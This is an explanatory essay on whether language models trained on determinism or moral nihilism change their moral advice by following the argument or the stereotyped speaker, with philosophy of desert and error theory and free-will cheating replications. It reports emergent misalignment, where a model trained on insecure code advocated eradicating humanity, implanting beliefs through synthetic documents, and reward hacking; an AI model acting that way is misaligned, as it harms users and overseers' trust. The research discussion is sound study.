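# Argument or speaker: separating a metaphysical belief from its typical holder when training language models

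## What is a counter-stereotypical framing, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A counter-stereotypical framing is a way of writing training text for a language model that separates a belief from the kind of person who usually holds it. Researchers could use it to find out why a model's moral judgements change after training on a philosophical claim, here either determinism or moral nihilism. Determinism is the view that earlier events and the laws of nature, or God's decree, fix every event, including human choices. Moral nihilism, also called error theory, is the view that moral claims purport to state facts but that no such facts exist.

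Suppose a developer trains a model on several thousand essays whose authors argue that nothing is right or wrong. Before the training, when a user asked whether to keep visiting an ailing uncle she finds tiresome, the model talked about how much the visits might mean to him. Afterwards, it answers more briefly that she has no duty to go and should stop if the visits bore her. The essays never mention uncles or advice of any sort, so the developer wants to know why the model's advice has become colder.

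The model may have drawn out what the essays imply. The essays deny that there are any duties, so there is no duty to visit one's uncle, and without one the tedium of visiting decides the matter. This would be *argument-following*, a moral shift that matches what the belief gives reason to conclude, whoever voices it.

Alternatively, the argument itself may not have made the model's advice cold. People who write essays against morality tend to sound detached, a little contemptuous of sentiment, and quick to tell readers to please themselves, or at least they have that reputation. The model may now be writing as such a person would, coldness included. This would be *speaker-following*, a moral shift that matches the character of the person voicing the belief, or of its *typical holder*, the kind of person who usually voices it in the model's training text.

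The reply about the uncle fits both explanations equally well, and so would a hundred more like it. Asking the model for its reasons does not help much, since a model imitating a nihilist would presumably give a nihilist's reasons. Both explanations could also be partly true. The developer needs a case where they predict different things.

### How a model takes in a belief

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, where a piece is a word or part of one. In pretraining, developers run the model on a huge collection of books, articles, code and forum posts, and adjust its internal numbers to raise the probability it gives to the actual next piece. For a text made of pieces x₁, …, xₙ, training lowers the sum over t of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). Each term is large when the model gave the actual next piece a low probability. *Finetuning* is further training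 on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Companies use it, for example, to turn the pretrained model into an assistant that answers questions.

A model finetuned on a handful of sentences tends to learn just those sentences. To teach it a claim that it will also use elsewhere, researchers use *synthetic document finetuning* (SDF), which trains the model further on many generated documents that treat the claim as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) start with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim holds, including background, supporting reasoning and likely consequences. A language model then proposes types of document that world might contain (textbooks, news articles, academic papers), proposes ideas for each type, and writes and revises the documents. Slocum and colleagues mixed 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages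 and trained the model to predict the next piece of text, as in pretraining. The ordinary pages, along with a tag at the start of each synthetic document, kept the model from bringing up the new claim in unrelated conversations.

One claim the researchers trained a model on was that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F. The finetuned model repeated this figure and also reasoned from it when asked to estimate a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance. An *implanted belief* is a claim that a model asserts and uses in this way after this kind of training.

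Nihilism is a different kind of claim from one about an oven temperature, and Slocum and colleagues list normative beliefs among the things they did not try to implant. *Social Priors* (2026) sorts the usual targets of SDF into facts about the world, the model's own situation and the behaviour of AI systems, and adds beliefs about the people who use the model. A metaphysical thesis does not fit neatly into any of these groups. How far an implanted belief spreads also varies. *learning new facts can change llm behaviour*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a model that came to treat some AI systems as moral persons, which changed its behaviour greatly in some settings and hardly at all in others.

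The recipe requires someone to write the description of the world, including the consequences, and this matters for the uncle case. An author who describes a world without moral facts and fills it with people who are indifferent to suffering has put the cold advice into the training data directly. The model would then be following neither its own argument nor a speaker's character in any interesting sense.

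### Why the belief brings a character with it

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model has to predict people in order to predict text well. In their example, an ex-colleague asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what both characters know and want. Marks and colleagues argue that pretraining on a whole corpus produces a large repertoire of such characters, and that later training selects and refines the one that answers users, which they call the Assistant.

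A character in this sense is usually called a *persona*, meaning a coherent set of traits and attitudes that a model can express as if it were one person. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a persona as whatever stays constant across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. A model that infers the persona can better predict the speaker's next document. Someone may write formally at work and casually to friends and still have one persona, because their values stay the same. *Voice* is the tone, vocabulary and self-presentation of a particular text, as distinct from its claims. Both the voice and the claims are evidence about the persona.

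The confound is that beliefs and temperaments are correlated in ordinary text. If cold people write most of the nihilist essays in a corpus, then an essay for nihilism is evidence of a cold author even when every sentence in it is polite. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one author in five is cold, and that a cold author is eight times as likely as a warm one to write a defence of nihilism. Before we see the essay, the odds that its author is cold are 1 to 4. Its thesis alone raises them to 8 to 4, which takes the probability from 20% to about 67%. Nobody has shown that models carry out this calculation, but a system that has learned to predict text from its likely authors should behave roughly as if it did. Training it on nihilist essays would then push it towards a cold persona as well as towards nihilism.

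Something like this seems to happen in a well-known case where the training data contains no argument. *Emergent misalignment* is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on narrow harmful data, extends to subjects the training never covered, and is not explained by a mere loss of competence. In the first demonstration, researchers finetuned GPT-4o only on insecure computer code, and the model then gave some users dangerous advice and advocated the eradication of humanity.

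Nothing in insecure code implies that humanity should be eradicated. Marks and colleagues explain the result by suggesting that a malicious character might write such code unprompted. They point out that the effect disappears when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. The code is the same, but writing it on request is no sign of malice. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, count three families of explanation in the literature, based on a latent persona, the intent or context that the data imply, and properties of the training process, and they judge the question open. Even if the persona account is right about code, it doesn't automatically apply to nihilism, because an essay for nihilism does contain premises, and some people think that a good deal follows from them.

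*Story Imprinting* (2026) provides better evidence that speakers affect a model's moral views. Its researchers finetuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 very short stories in which one character defends a position on moral priorities, either safeguarding future generations or helping people alive today. A sweatshirt or branded cup linked each advocate to a university, a detail with no bearing on the merits of either position. When advocates from elite universities such as Yale defended future generations, 54.8% of the model's free-form answers favored future generations too. The figure was 21.1% when those advocates defended people alive today, and 27.5% when the researchers assigned universities at random.

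A second test in the same experiment, in which the models chose between fictional charities, gave a less clear result. Stories with randomly assigned universities had already raised the share of future-focused choices from 16.3% to 69.2%, so the sweatshirts did not cause that increase. The experiment also concerns which side of a debate a model takes, whereas the uncle case concerns what else a model adopts along with the side it takes. The experiment therefore suggests that speaker-following could happen with nihilism, but doesn't show that it does.

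### Writing against the stereotype

The remedy is to break the association in the training documents, and there are two ways to do it.

An *atypical speaker* is a document's author or character who holds the belief but lacks the traits associated with its typical holder. The claim stays and the person changes. Suppose that the typical determinist in a model's pretraining text is a brisk secular debunker of free will. A document with an atypical speaker might then run like this (the passage is an invented illustration):

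> I buried Tom Ashby on Thursday. On Friday his widow asked me whether he could have chosen not to drive that night, and I told her what I have preached for thirty years. God settled that choice, and every other choice Tom ever made, before there was a road for him to drive on. Then I stayed and did the washing-up.

The pastor is as thorough a determinist as any physicist, and he draws no moral conclusion from determinism. But he is an imperfect example of a counter-stereotypical speaker. His determinism involves God, so the content changes along with the speaker, and a reader raised among Calvinists would find nothing unusual in him. Which speakers are atypical for a particular model depends on the text it was trained on, so an experimenter would have to measure this.

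A *counter-stereotypical pairing* works on the content. It joins the belief to an implication, or to a second belief, that its typical holder would not be expected to accept. Here is a hospice nurse, also invented:

> My sister thinks that if I really believed morality was a fiction I'd be watching the clock. I do believe it. No fact makes it wrong to leave Mr Dunne on his own tonight, or silly to sit with him. I want to sit with him, so I'm fetching the chair.

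The pairing is between nihilism and what the nurse infers from it. She reasons that if nothing is wrong, nothing counts against kindness, so she may act on the affection she has. She is an unusual nihilist, but the pairing does not depend on that, because an encyclopaedia entry could present the same inference in an impersonal voice.

The developer with the cold model rewrites the nihilist essays so that their authors are people like the nurse. She removes the remark about the chair, leaves the arguments unchanged and trains a fresh copy. If the first model was following the speaker, the new one should give warmer advice about the uncle. To extend the invented example above, suppose that signs of tenderness in a document are sixteen times as likely from a warm author as from a cold one, whatever the thesis. The odds of a cold author then fall from 2:1 to 1:8, or about 11%, even though the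 thesis is the same. If the first model was following the argument, the new one should still tell the user that she has no duty to visit, because the argument is still in the essays.

A warmer answer would be fairly good evidence that the speaker, rather than the argument, drives the shift, provided the new model still held the belief. We would need to check that it did, because training on a voice can also instil beliefs. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) examines this effect with beliefs such as that one is worthless or unlovable. A tender voice might teach the model that tenderness matters, and so weaken the nihilism it was meant to convey. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The argument might drive the shift, or a few thousand nurses in the training data might be too few to outweigh what the model had already learned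 about nihilists.

Pairings are less useful for diagnosis. If the documents include the nurse's full reasoning and the model's advice becomes warmer, the model may have adopted her character or accepted her inference, and the developer still can't tell which. In practice, pairings are more useful for testing whether a belief can acquire a new association, wherever the old one came from.

The answer matters because developers already use synthetic documents to shape models' values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of the model's intended behaviour. They found that two models with identical later training could end up with different values depending on the specification. Such documents do not always work as intended. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers generated about 56,000 documents presenting reward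 hacking, the exploitation of flaws in how a task is scored, as compatible with good behaviour. The documents did not protect the model from emergent misalignment when it learned to reward hack.

Anyone who writes documents of this kind about determinism or nihilism chooses who is speaking in them, even if only by default. If moral shifts come from the speaker, the developer in the uncle case can prevent the cold advice by changing the voice of her essays while keeping every claim. If the shifts come from the argument, a kinder voice will only change the tone of the advice, and she will have to change the claims or leave the essays out.

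## What do determinism and moral nihilism imply for moral judgement, whoever holds them?

We can tell that someone is following an argument only if we know what the argument supports. Determinism and moral nihilism both support less than their reputations suggest. Determinism gives some reason to think that wrongdoers don't deserve to suffer, but only when combined with a second premise that many determinists reject. Nihilism implies that nothing is right or wrong, and it doesn't recommend any action. Neither view gives anyone a reason to cheat, or to tell a stranger to stop visiting her uncle.

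### From determinism to desert

The free will debate is mostly about one kind of responsibility, which Derk Pereboom, a leading sceptic about free will, calls *basic desert*. In this sense, a person who knowingly does wrong deserves blame just because she did it, whether or not blaming her would do any good. Gregg Caruso, another sceptic, isolates the idea with a thought experiment in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018). An all-knowing judge decides how to treat people after they have died. Nothing the judge does can deter anyone, reform the dead or keep the living safe. If the judge still has a reason to treat a murderer worse than his victim, that reason must be basic desert.

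Sceptics think the judge has no such reason. Their argument from determinism runs roughly as follows:

1. If determinism is true, factors beyond a person's control fix everything she does.
2. A person deserves to suffer for an act, in the basic sense, only if she had a kind of control over it that this fixing rules out.
3. So if determinism is true, nobody deserves to suffer simply for what they did.
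4. Retributive punishment rests on the claim that the wrongdoer deserves to suffer. So if determinism is true, retributive punishment has no justification.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Some philosophers defend it by saying that a determined agent could not have done otherwise, and that nobody deserves to suffer for what they could not avoid. Others say that the agent is not the ultimate source of her act, whether or not she had alternatives.

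Pereboom supports premise 2 with a story about a man called Plum. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to often reason selfishly, and in his present circumstances this reasoning inevitably leads him to kill a man called White. No irresistible desire drives him, and he is generally able to regulate his conduct by moral reasons. He therefore meets the leading conditions for responsibility proposed by *compatibilists*, philosophers who think that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true. Yet many people find it hard to believe that Plum deserves to suffer. The story is one of a series of four, and in the last, natural causes make Plum reason the same way. Pereboom challenges compatibilists to say where in the series Plum becomes responsible, and why.

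Galen Strawson's Basic Argument reaches a similar conclusion without relying on determinism. What a person does for a reason depends on what she is like mentally. To be truly responsible for the act, she would have to be responsible for being that way, which means she must have chosen to be that way. But she could choose that only on the basis of preferences she already had, and she would have had to choose those too, based on still earlier ones. This regress has no end, so nobody is ultimately responsible for anything.

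Most contemporary sceptics likewise avoid relying on determinism. Pereboom thinks we lack basic desert whether or not determinism is true, because if a choice were undetermined, the agent would not have settled it. An essay can therefore assert determinism without mentioning desert, or deny desert without taking a position on determinism. If a model trained on bare assertions of determinism stopped endorsing retribution, it would have had to learn premise 2 elsewhere.

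### What the sceptics keep

The conclusion concerns desert, and much of ordinary morality does not depend on desert. If a degenerative brain disease turned a man into a serial killer, we might decide that he deserves no blame and still think his killings were terrible. Peter van Inwagen, who believes in free will, objects that nobody can consistently call an act shoddy and deny that its agent was responsible for it. He knew a philosopher who denied moral responsibility in print but, when someone stole his books, called it a shoddy thing to do. The sceptics reply that to call an act bad we need only some ground for telling bad acts from good ones, and utilitarianism, for instance, provides one that does not depend on desert.

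Obligation is harder to reconcile with determinism. Many philosophers agree with Kant that a person ought to do something only if she can do it. If determinism means that a thief could not have refrained from stealing, then it is false that he ought to have refrained. And if wrong acts are those we ought not to do, his theft wasn't wrong. Bruce Waller, another sceptic, rejects Kant's principle. Pereboom keeps it but weakens both "ought" and "can". On his reading, "you ought to stop stealing" recommends stopping as the better course, and it is appropriate as long as we don't know that the thief will fail to find the motivation. Hearing the recommendation may even help him find that motivation. This "ought" is enough for advice, but it is weaker than the one most people use when they accuse someone.

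Punishment can still be justified on grounds other than desert. A deterrence theory justifies it by the crimes it prevents. Critics object that if framing an innocent man would prevent enough crime, the theory seems to imply that we should frame him. Jean Hampton proposed instead that punishment should teach the wrongdoer the moral reasons against what he did, though Pereboom doubts that adult criminals, most of whom already know the moral code, would learn much from it.

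Caruso and Pereboom prefer an analogy with quarantine. We may confine the carrier of a dangerous disease even though she is not to blame for catching it, because other people have a right to protect themselves. They argue that the same right allows us to confine a dangerous criminal even though he does not deserve to suffer. The analogy also limits what we may do to him. In *Free Will Skepticism and Its Implications*, Caruso adopts a principle of least infringement, which says that the state must use the mildest measures that will protect the public. He thinks this rules out the death penalty and the most common kinds of prison. We would also have a duty to try to rehabilitate the criminal, as we have a duty to try to cure the patient.

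The argument is therefore more directly about why to punish than how much. Sentences would probably become milder under the quarantine model, but a determinist who cared only about deterrence could favour a harsher sentence than a retributivist would, if it frightened enough people. Whether a language model becomes more lenient or harsher after learning determinism is therefore not enough to establish whether it followed the argument.

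Some of our everyday responses to wrongdoers can also remain. In *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered*, Caruso and Pereboom still allow asking people why they acted as they did and demanding apologies. They justify these responses by their aims, such as mending a relationship or improving the wrongdoer's character. They also keep civil liability, since a court can make a careless driver compensate his victim without deciding that he deserves to suffer.

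It is harder to tell whether coldness comes from determinism or from the temperament of the person who holds it. P. F. Strawson argued in 1962 that blame and praise rest on attitudes such as resentment, gratitude and guilt, which belong to ordinary relationships and need no metaphysical justification. He thought that if determinism did force us to give up these attitudes, we would be left with an "objective attitude", in which we see other people as things to manage. If he was right about that, a determinist who gave up blame would have a reason for becoming colder that was unrelated to her temperament.

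Pereboom argues that the sceptic need not become cold towards other people. He accepts that she must give up resentment and indignation, because they presuppose basic desert, but argues that a friend's disappointment or sorrow can convey the same thing and usually does less damage. Someone who has behaved badly can feel deep sorrow about it without guilt, and still resolve to change. We can also be thankful to a small child for a kindness without supposing that she deserves praise. This defence is plausible, but it doesn't show that the sceptic will in fact stay warm.

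A free will sceptic doesn't have to become passive. Caruso points out that sceptics think people do deliberate and choose, and deny only that people have ultimate control over what goes into their choices. A determinist who concludes that trying is pointless is mistaken, because on her own view trying is one of the causes of what happens.

Saul Smilansky agrees that nobody has the free will that basic desert requires, but he fears that widespread disbelief in free will would cause distress and threaten morality, so he would let people keep their illusion. He is predicting how people would behave if they stopped believing in free will, which psychologists have tried to test. His prediction could be right even if that behaviour did not logically follow from the disbelief.

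### Determinists who keep blame

Compatibilists reject premise 2. Waller (2011), an opponent of their view, describes their reasoning in *Against Moral Responsibility*. They are sure that people are morally responsible, and they agree that nobody has a miraculous power to make himself from scratch, so they conclude that responsibility must require something more modest. Popular candidates include the ability to respond to reasons and identification with one's own desires. Waller thinks this reasoning is backwards. Daniel Dennett, a compatibilist, replies that doubts about culpability come from revering an absolutist ideal that we never needed.

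Some compatibilists accept that Plum is responsible despite what the neuroscientists did to him, which many people find incredible. Others look for a difference between Plum and an ordinary person in a deterministic world, such as the fact that somebody designed Plum to kill. Sceptics respond by removing the difference from the story, for example by leaving out the designers.

Dennett and Manuel Vargas also defend a kind of desert that is not basic. Within the practice of blaming, we say that the thief deserves punishment because he stole, but we keep the practice because it has good effects. Similarly, a football referee awards a penalty because of the foul, without considering the good of the game, even though the rule exists for that purpose. On this view, a determinist can still sincerely say "he deserved it" while agreeing with Pereboom that no one deserves punishment in the basic sense.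 *Free Will Skeptics Can Have Their Basic Desert and Eat It Too* argues that a sceptic can keep even basic desert.

John Calvin and Jonathan Edwards held that God had ordained everything that happens, and both readily blamed sinners. Calvin, the sixteenth-century reformer, distinguished necessity from compulsion. He argued that fallen people sin necessarily, because their wills are corrupt, but that nobody forces them to sin. They do it because they want to. He pointed out that God is necessarily good and is still good willingly.

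Edwards, a New England minister, developed this position in *Freedom of the Will* (1754). He separated natural inability, as when a prisoner can't leave because the door is locked, from moral inability, as when a man can't bring himself to leave because he has no wish to. He argued that only natural inability excuses a person. He also held that a disposition is vicious because of its nature, not its cause, so tracing a man's malice to something before his birth does not make it less malicious.

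Edwards also used a regress much like Galen Strawson's. If every free choice had to come from an earlier free choice, there could never be a first one, so self-determination of that kind is impossible. Strawson infers that nobody is ultimately responsible, meaning responsible in a way that could make it just to send them to hell. Edwards, who is best remembered for a sermon about people being sent to hell, had no doubt that people were guilty, so he inferred that responsibility never required self-determination.

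Plum's case is more awkward for a Calvinist than for a secular compatibilist. The Calvinist can't excuse Plum because someone planned the murder in advance, since he believes God planned every murder. He has to take the hard line and hold Plum responsible, but that position is open to him. So the pastor in the earlier illustration, who told a widow that God had settled her husband's choice to drive, could be a thorough determinist and still hold the husband at fault. A model that learned determinism from sermons like his, including their reasons, and kept all its retributive judgements would be following the argument it had read.

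### Does nihilism permit everything?

Determinism and nihilism are related. Some philosophers arrive at nihilism by arguing that nothing could be morally bad unless people had a kind of unrestricted autonomy, which they lack. J. L. Mackie reached it differently, arguing in *Ethics* (1977) that there are no objective values, and that people have to make morality and cannot discover it.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* (2007), Richard Joyce, himself an error theorist, divides the usual argument into two steps. The first identifies something essential to moral talk, as the idea of release during burning was essential to talk of phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. For Mackie, this is a demand that binds people whatever they want, so "stealing is wrong" means that even a thief who enjoys stealing and will never be caught must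 not do it. The second step is to show that no such demands exist. It follows that claims such as "stealing is wrong" are untrue, as claims about phlogiston are.

Lecture notes from Pomona College quote Mackie's claim that values "are not part of the fabric of the world" and then present his two arguments. In the argument from relativity, Mackie thought that differences between moral codes were easier to explain by people's different ways of life than by some people perceiving moral facts better than others. The argument from queerness is that objective values would be very strange, unlike anything else we know of, and that we would need a special faculty to detect them.

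Mackie did not think that denying objective values settled how to live. He wrote that first-order judgements, those about what to do, are "not necessarily affected by the truth or falsity of a second order view" (quoted in *J. L. Mackie*, a page of quotations from his work). People could go on caring about things and thinking them wrong, though nothing in the world would back up their concern. His book also sketches a practical moral system, and *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* argues that he was not a moral nihilist of any kind.

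The popular view of nihilism is less relaxed. Its slogan is that if God is dead, everything is permitted, an aphorism that, as Boston Review notes, Sartre attributed to Dostoevsky's Ivan Karamazov. Put God aside and the inference from nihilism looks like this:

1. "Lying is impermissible" is false, because nothing has the property of being impermissible.
2. So lying is not impermissible.
3. Every action is either permissible or impermissible.
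4. So lying is permissible.

The same goes for murder and everything else. But calling lying morally permissible also seems to give it a moral status, and the error theorist says nothing has one, so she must reject that conclusion too. If the inference is sound, she contradicts herself, and philosophers such as Christine Tiefensee have used it to argue against error theory on these grounds.

Streumer and Wodak (2021), in *Why formal objections to the error theory fail*, reject line 3. They ask us to imagine a community that sorts all objects into the spiritually pure and the spiritually impure. We don't believe in spiritual purity, so we deny that a certain house is impure. We haven't thereby admitted that it is pure, though a member of the community might think we have. The community took "Every object is pure or impure" to be a truth of logic, but it is true only if there is such a thing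 as purity. Similarly, line 3 is true only if actions have moral statuses. The prefix "im-" also doesn't always mean "not", since a stone is neither mortal nor immortal.

Error theorists can also explain why it is tempting to infer that lying is allowed from the claim that it isn't forbidden. We normally assume that every act is either allowed or forbidden, so someone who says that lying isn't forbidden suggests that it is fine. She can cancel that suggestion by adding that lying isn't allowed either. Some error theorists prefer to reject the argument at an earlier step, by saying that "lying is impermissible" and its denial are both neither true nor false. Streumer and Wodak find this less natural. If nobody has supernatural powers, "Barack Obama has supernatural powers" seems plainly false, and its denial plainly true.

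Tiefensee and Gregory Wheeler replied in 2022 that the formal objections are sound after all, and Streumer and Wodak answered them the next year. Hamer (2026), in *Permissibility and Justifying Reasons in the Formal Objection to Moral Error Theory*, tries to save line 3 by distinguishing two senses of "permissible". When we say that it is permissible to kill in self-defence, we mean that something justifies an act that would otherwise be wrong. This is strong permission. When we say that it is permissible to pour some coffee, we mean only that there is no reason against it. This is weak permission, which Hamer defines as the absence of strong impermissibility:

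PE⁻φ ≝ ¬IM⁺φ

Here φ is any action, PE⁻ means "weakly permissible" and IM⁺ means "strongly impermissible", or ruled out by a moral reason. If there are no moral reasons, every action is weakly permissible and none is strongly permissible. Hamer defines weak impermissibility in the same way, as the absence of strong permission, so every action is weakly impermissible too. He concedes that this notion is odd, and his defence of error theory doesn't need it. Nobody has banned parking on the moon, but nobody has authorised it either. Similarly, the slogan means only that no moral reason rules any action out, not that moral reasons permit every action.

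Error theory implies that the user with the tiresome uncle has no moral duty to visit him, but not that she should stop if the visits bore her. That advice needs the further premise that her boredom counts and his loneliness doesn't, which nihilism does not supply. If she is fond of him, she has as much reason to go as she ever had. Joyce notes that error theorists usually accept non-moral "oughts", such as those of prudence, and that they can despise and oppose what the Nazis did as vehemently as anyone while denying that it was morally wrong.

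A more thorough nihilism gives the cold advice even less support. IAI's *What If There's Nothing You Should Do?* defends an error theory about all normative judgements, including those about reasons for action. If this theory is true, "you should stop going" and "you should keep going" are both false.

Nihilism can change how people act. A niece who visits a relative only out of duty would lose her only reason for going if she became a nihilist, and her reasoning would be sound if she then stayed at home. So colder advice is not always a sign that the adviser has taken on a typical nihilist's temperament. Whether such advice follows from nihilism depends on what else the person giving or receiving it cares about.

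### Abolish, pretend or go on believing

Philosophers call the question of what to do after accepting error theory the "Now What?" problem (Morris 2025, reviewing Joyce's *Morality*). Richard Garner, an abolitionist, would have us drop moral talk because he thinks it inflames our quarrels and makes them harder to settle. Joyce would keep it as a useful fiction, because thinking of an act as forbidden can help a person resist temptation. That person would say that stealing is wrong without asserting it, much as an actor says his lines. Jonas Olson recommends that we keep our ordinary moral beliefs in daily life and remember only when doing philosophy that they are false. *Limited Revisionism and Error Theory* adds the option of slightly changing the meaning of moral words so that they no longer carry the problematic commitment.

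Each of these has problems. IAI lists the standard objections: giving up the belief that lying is wrong would have bad consequences, pretending that it is wrong won't stop anyone from lying, and it is hard to knowingly hold inconsistent beliefs. If the error extends to all reasons, there is also no fact about which policy we should adopt.

Garner, Joyce and Olson all accept moral error theory, but they would respond differently to a child who asked whether lying is wrong. Garner would talk about what lying does to people. Joyce could say yes as part of a useful fiction, and Olson could say yes and believe it. Error theory determines the answer only when someone seriously asks whether it is true that lying is wrong. Joyce and Olson would therefore see no objectionable inconsistency in a model that believed error theory and still condemned lies in ordinary conversation.

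### Sorting the judgements

The second column of the table below lists judgements that the standard argument gives a reason to revise. For determinism, that argument includes premise 2. The third column lists changes that the belief alone gives no reason to make. For example, a nihilist has to stop saying that cruelty is truly wrong, but she can still mind it. Retribution loses its justification under either belief, since an error theorist does not believe in moral desert.

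| Belief | Judgements the argument bears on | Judgements only the stereotype predicts | Judgements on which philosophers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinism | Whether wrongdoers deserve to suffer; whether desert can justify retributive punishment; whether resentment and indignation are fitting | That cheating or cruelty is acceptable; that there is no point in trying or deliberating; that society may not restrain dangerous people | Whether blame survives, as compatibilists, Calvin and Edwards hold; whether a wrongdoer ought to have acted otherwise; how severe punishment should be; whether life without blame would be colder |
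| Moral nihilism | Whether any act is truly right, wrong or obligatory; whether anyone morally deserves punishment or reward | That other people's suffering is unimportant; that one should please oneself; that cheating is a good idea if nobody finds out | Whether everything is permitted, and in what sense; whether prudential and other non-moral reasons survive; whether to go on calling acts wrong |

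## Do people's morals change when they are led to doubt free will or moral truth?

Being led to doubt free will or moral truth probably doesn't change people's morals much, at least when they have only read a page or two. Since 2008, psychologists have run dozens of experiments in which people read something against free will and then, for example, get a chance to cheat or decide how long a killer should spend in prison. A lighter sentence is closer to what the argument supports, while only the stereotype of a determinist would lead us to expect more cheating. Early studies found both lighter sentences and more cheating, but larger ones have mostly found neither.

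### Cheating after a page of Crick

In *The value of believing in free will*, Vohs and Schooler (2008) gave 30 students a passage from a book by Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. Half read a section in which Crick dismisses free will as an illusion, and the other half read a section about consciousness that doesn't mention free will. All the students then did 20 mental arithmetic problems on a computer and earned money for each correct answer. The experimenter said a glitch would make the answer appear on the screen unless they pressed the space bar as soon as they saw the problem, and asked them to press it and work honestly. Students who had read the section dismissing free will let the answers appear more often. The difference between the two groups' averages was large, at 0.88 standard deviations (d = 0.88).

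In the first experiment, people could cheat simply by not pressing a key, so the second required them to cheat actively. About 120 people took part, in five groups. Some groups spent a minute thinking about each of 15 statements, which were determinist, in favour of free will or neutral, depending on the group. They then took a 15-question test at $1 per correct answer, and the experimenter left them to mark their own work and take the money. The determinist group took about $10.50 each and the others a little over $7. Another group read the determinist statements but had no chance to cheat, and earned about $7 each, so the statements had not made people better at the test.

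In the second experiment, the researchers had no answer sheets from the people who paid themselves, so they divided each group's total takings by its size. Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 136)* (2018) objects that nobody can run the reported analysis without knowing how much individuals within a group differed. The published effect also turned out to be too large. When the Open Science Collaboration set out to repeat about a hundred psychology findings, the team that took on this paper learned of the error from the original researchers and chose to repeat the first experiment instead. With 58 participants, they found no significant difference in cheating (p = .44).

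*Many Labs 5* (2020) tested whether Crick's prose had been too difficult or the questionnaire about free will too unreliable. Its 621 participants received either a close copy of the original procedure or a version with an easier text and a better questionnaire, and the changes made no difference. Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues (2020), in *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?*, ran five more studies online, three of which gave people a chance to cheat by overstating their score on a 15-question test.

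| Experiment | Participants | Material | Belief in free will | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vohs and Schooler, first experiment | 30 | Crick passage | Lower (d = 1.20) | More (d = 0.88) |
| Open Science Collaboration | 58 | Crick passage | No detectable change | No significant difference |
| *Many Labs 5* | 621 | Crick passage or easier text | No detectable change (d = 0.06) | No detectable change (d = 0.08) |
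| Nadelhoffer and colleagues, study 2 | 283 | Crick passage | No detectable change | Claimed 9.5 correct, against 10.3 in the control group |
| Nadelhoffer and colleagues, study 3 | 268 | Crick passage | No detectable change | Claimed 9.8 correct, against 10.1 |
| Nadelhoffer and colleagues, study 5 | 982 | 15 statements | Slightly lower (d = 0.15) | Claimed 9.9 correct, against 10.1 |

Study 5 is the most informative of these because the statements did weaken participants' belief in free will, yet those participants claimed no more correct answers than the control group.

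In *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences*, Genschow, Cracco, Schooler and colleagues (2022) pooled 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Reading or watching something against free will lowered belief in it by 0.29 standard deviations and raised belief in determinism by 0.17. In the eight experiments that measured cheating, it rose by an average of 0.39, but the confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 0.91. Small studies tended to report large effects and large studies none, as we would expect if small studies that found nothing were missing from the data. Correcting for this reduced the estimate to zero, though the researchers warn that eight experiments are too few for the correction to be reliable. A broader analysis of antisocial behaviour, including prejudice and refusing to help, found an effect of 0.33, which also fell to zero after correction.

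These null results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the texts changed participants' beliefs only slightly. Suppose that belief in free will correlates with honesty at 0.3, a fairly strong link between an opinion and a habit. A text that lowers the belief by 0.29 standard deviations would then lower honesty by only about 0.09 (0.29 × 0.3). To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need roughly 2,000 people in each group, and the largest study in the table had 491. The replications are strong evidence against the large effect that Vohs and Schooler reported, but they don't show how someone would behave after really giving up belief in free will. Few participants seem to have done so, since the effect on belief faded within the session.

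### Who was speaking?

Even if the original result had held up, it would not have shown whether people were following the argument or the speaker. The Crick passage came with a picture of him and a short description of who he was. *Does Belief in Free Will Make Us Better People?*, published in Big Questions Online, uses the passage as an example of scholars' "unwavering certitude". Crick tells his readers that their joys, sorrows and ambitions are only the behaviour of nerve cells, and that "Who you are is nothing but a pack of neurons". A student who cheats after reading this may have concluded that she can't help what she does, or she may have briefly picked up Crick's dismissive attitude towards feelings like hers.

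The control passage partly addresses this problem. Crick wrote it too, and it came with the same picture and description, so his fame cannot explain a difference between the groups. But he comes across as a brusque debunker only in the passage that argues the thesis. To separate the effect of the thesis from the effect of his manner, the researchers would have needed a third group who read the same claims from a gentler author. They found no difference in mood between the groups, but a reader can pick up an author's attitude to morality without a change in mood.

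The 15 statements in the second experiment had no named author. Nadelhoffer and colleagues give the example "Science has demonstrated that free will is an illusion". Such statements come about as close as these experiments get to presenting a belief without a speaker, though they still have a certain tone. If they had reliably made people cheat, Crick's personality could not have been the cause.

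Vohs and Schooler's own explanation was a kind of argument-following. As Nadelhoffer and colleagues describe it, readers who came to doubt free will inferred that morality somehow depends on it, or felt that they couldn't change how they acted. The second thought is fatalism, which determinism doesn't support, but people follow bad arguments too. Someone who cheats after learning about determinism may be reasoning badly rather than imitating anyone. Judgements that only the stereotype predicts are therefore weaker evidence of speaker-following than they seem.

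Some evidence suggests that readers take away more than determinism. Genschow and colleagues found that texts against free will slightly raised belief in fate and lowered belief in dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the body, by about as much as they lowered belief in free will. The drop in dualism is not surprising when the text describes readers as packs of neurons. With these beliefs shifting too, any change in behaviour could have come from one of them.

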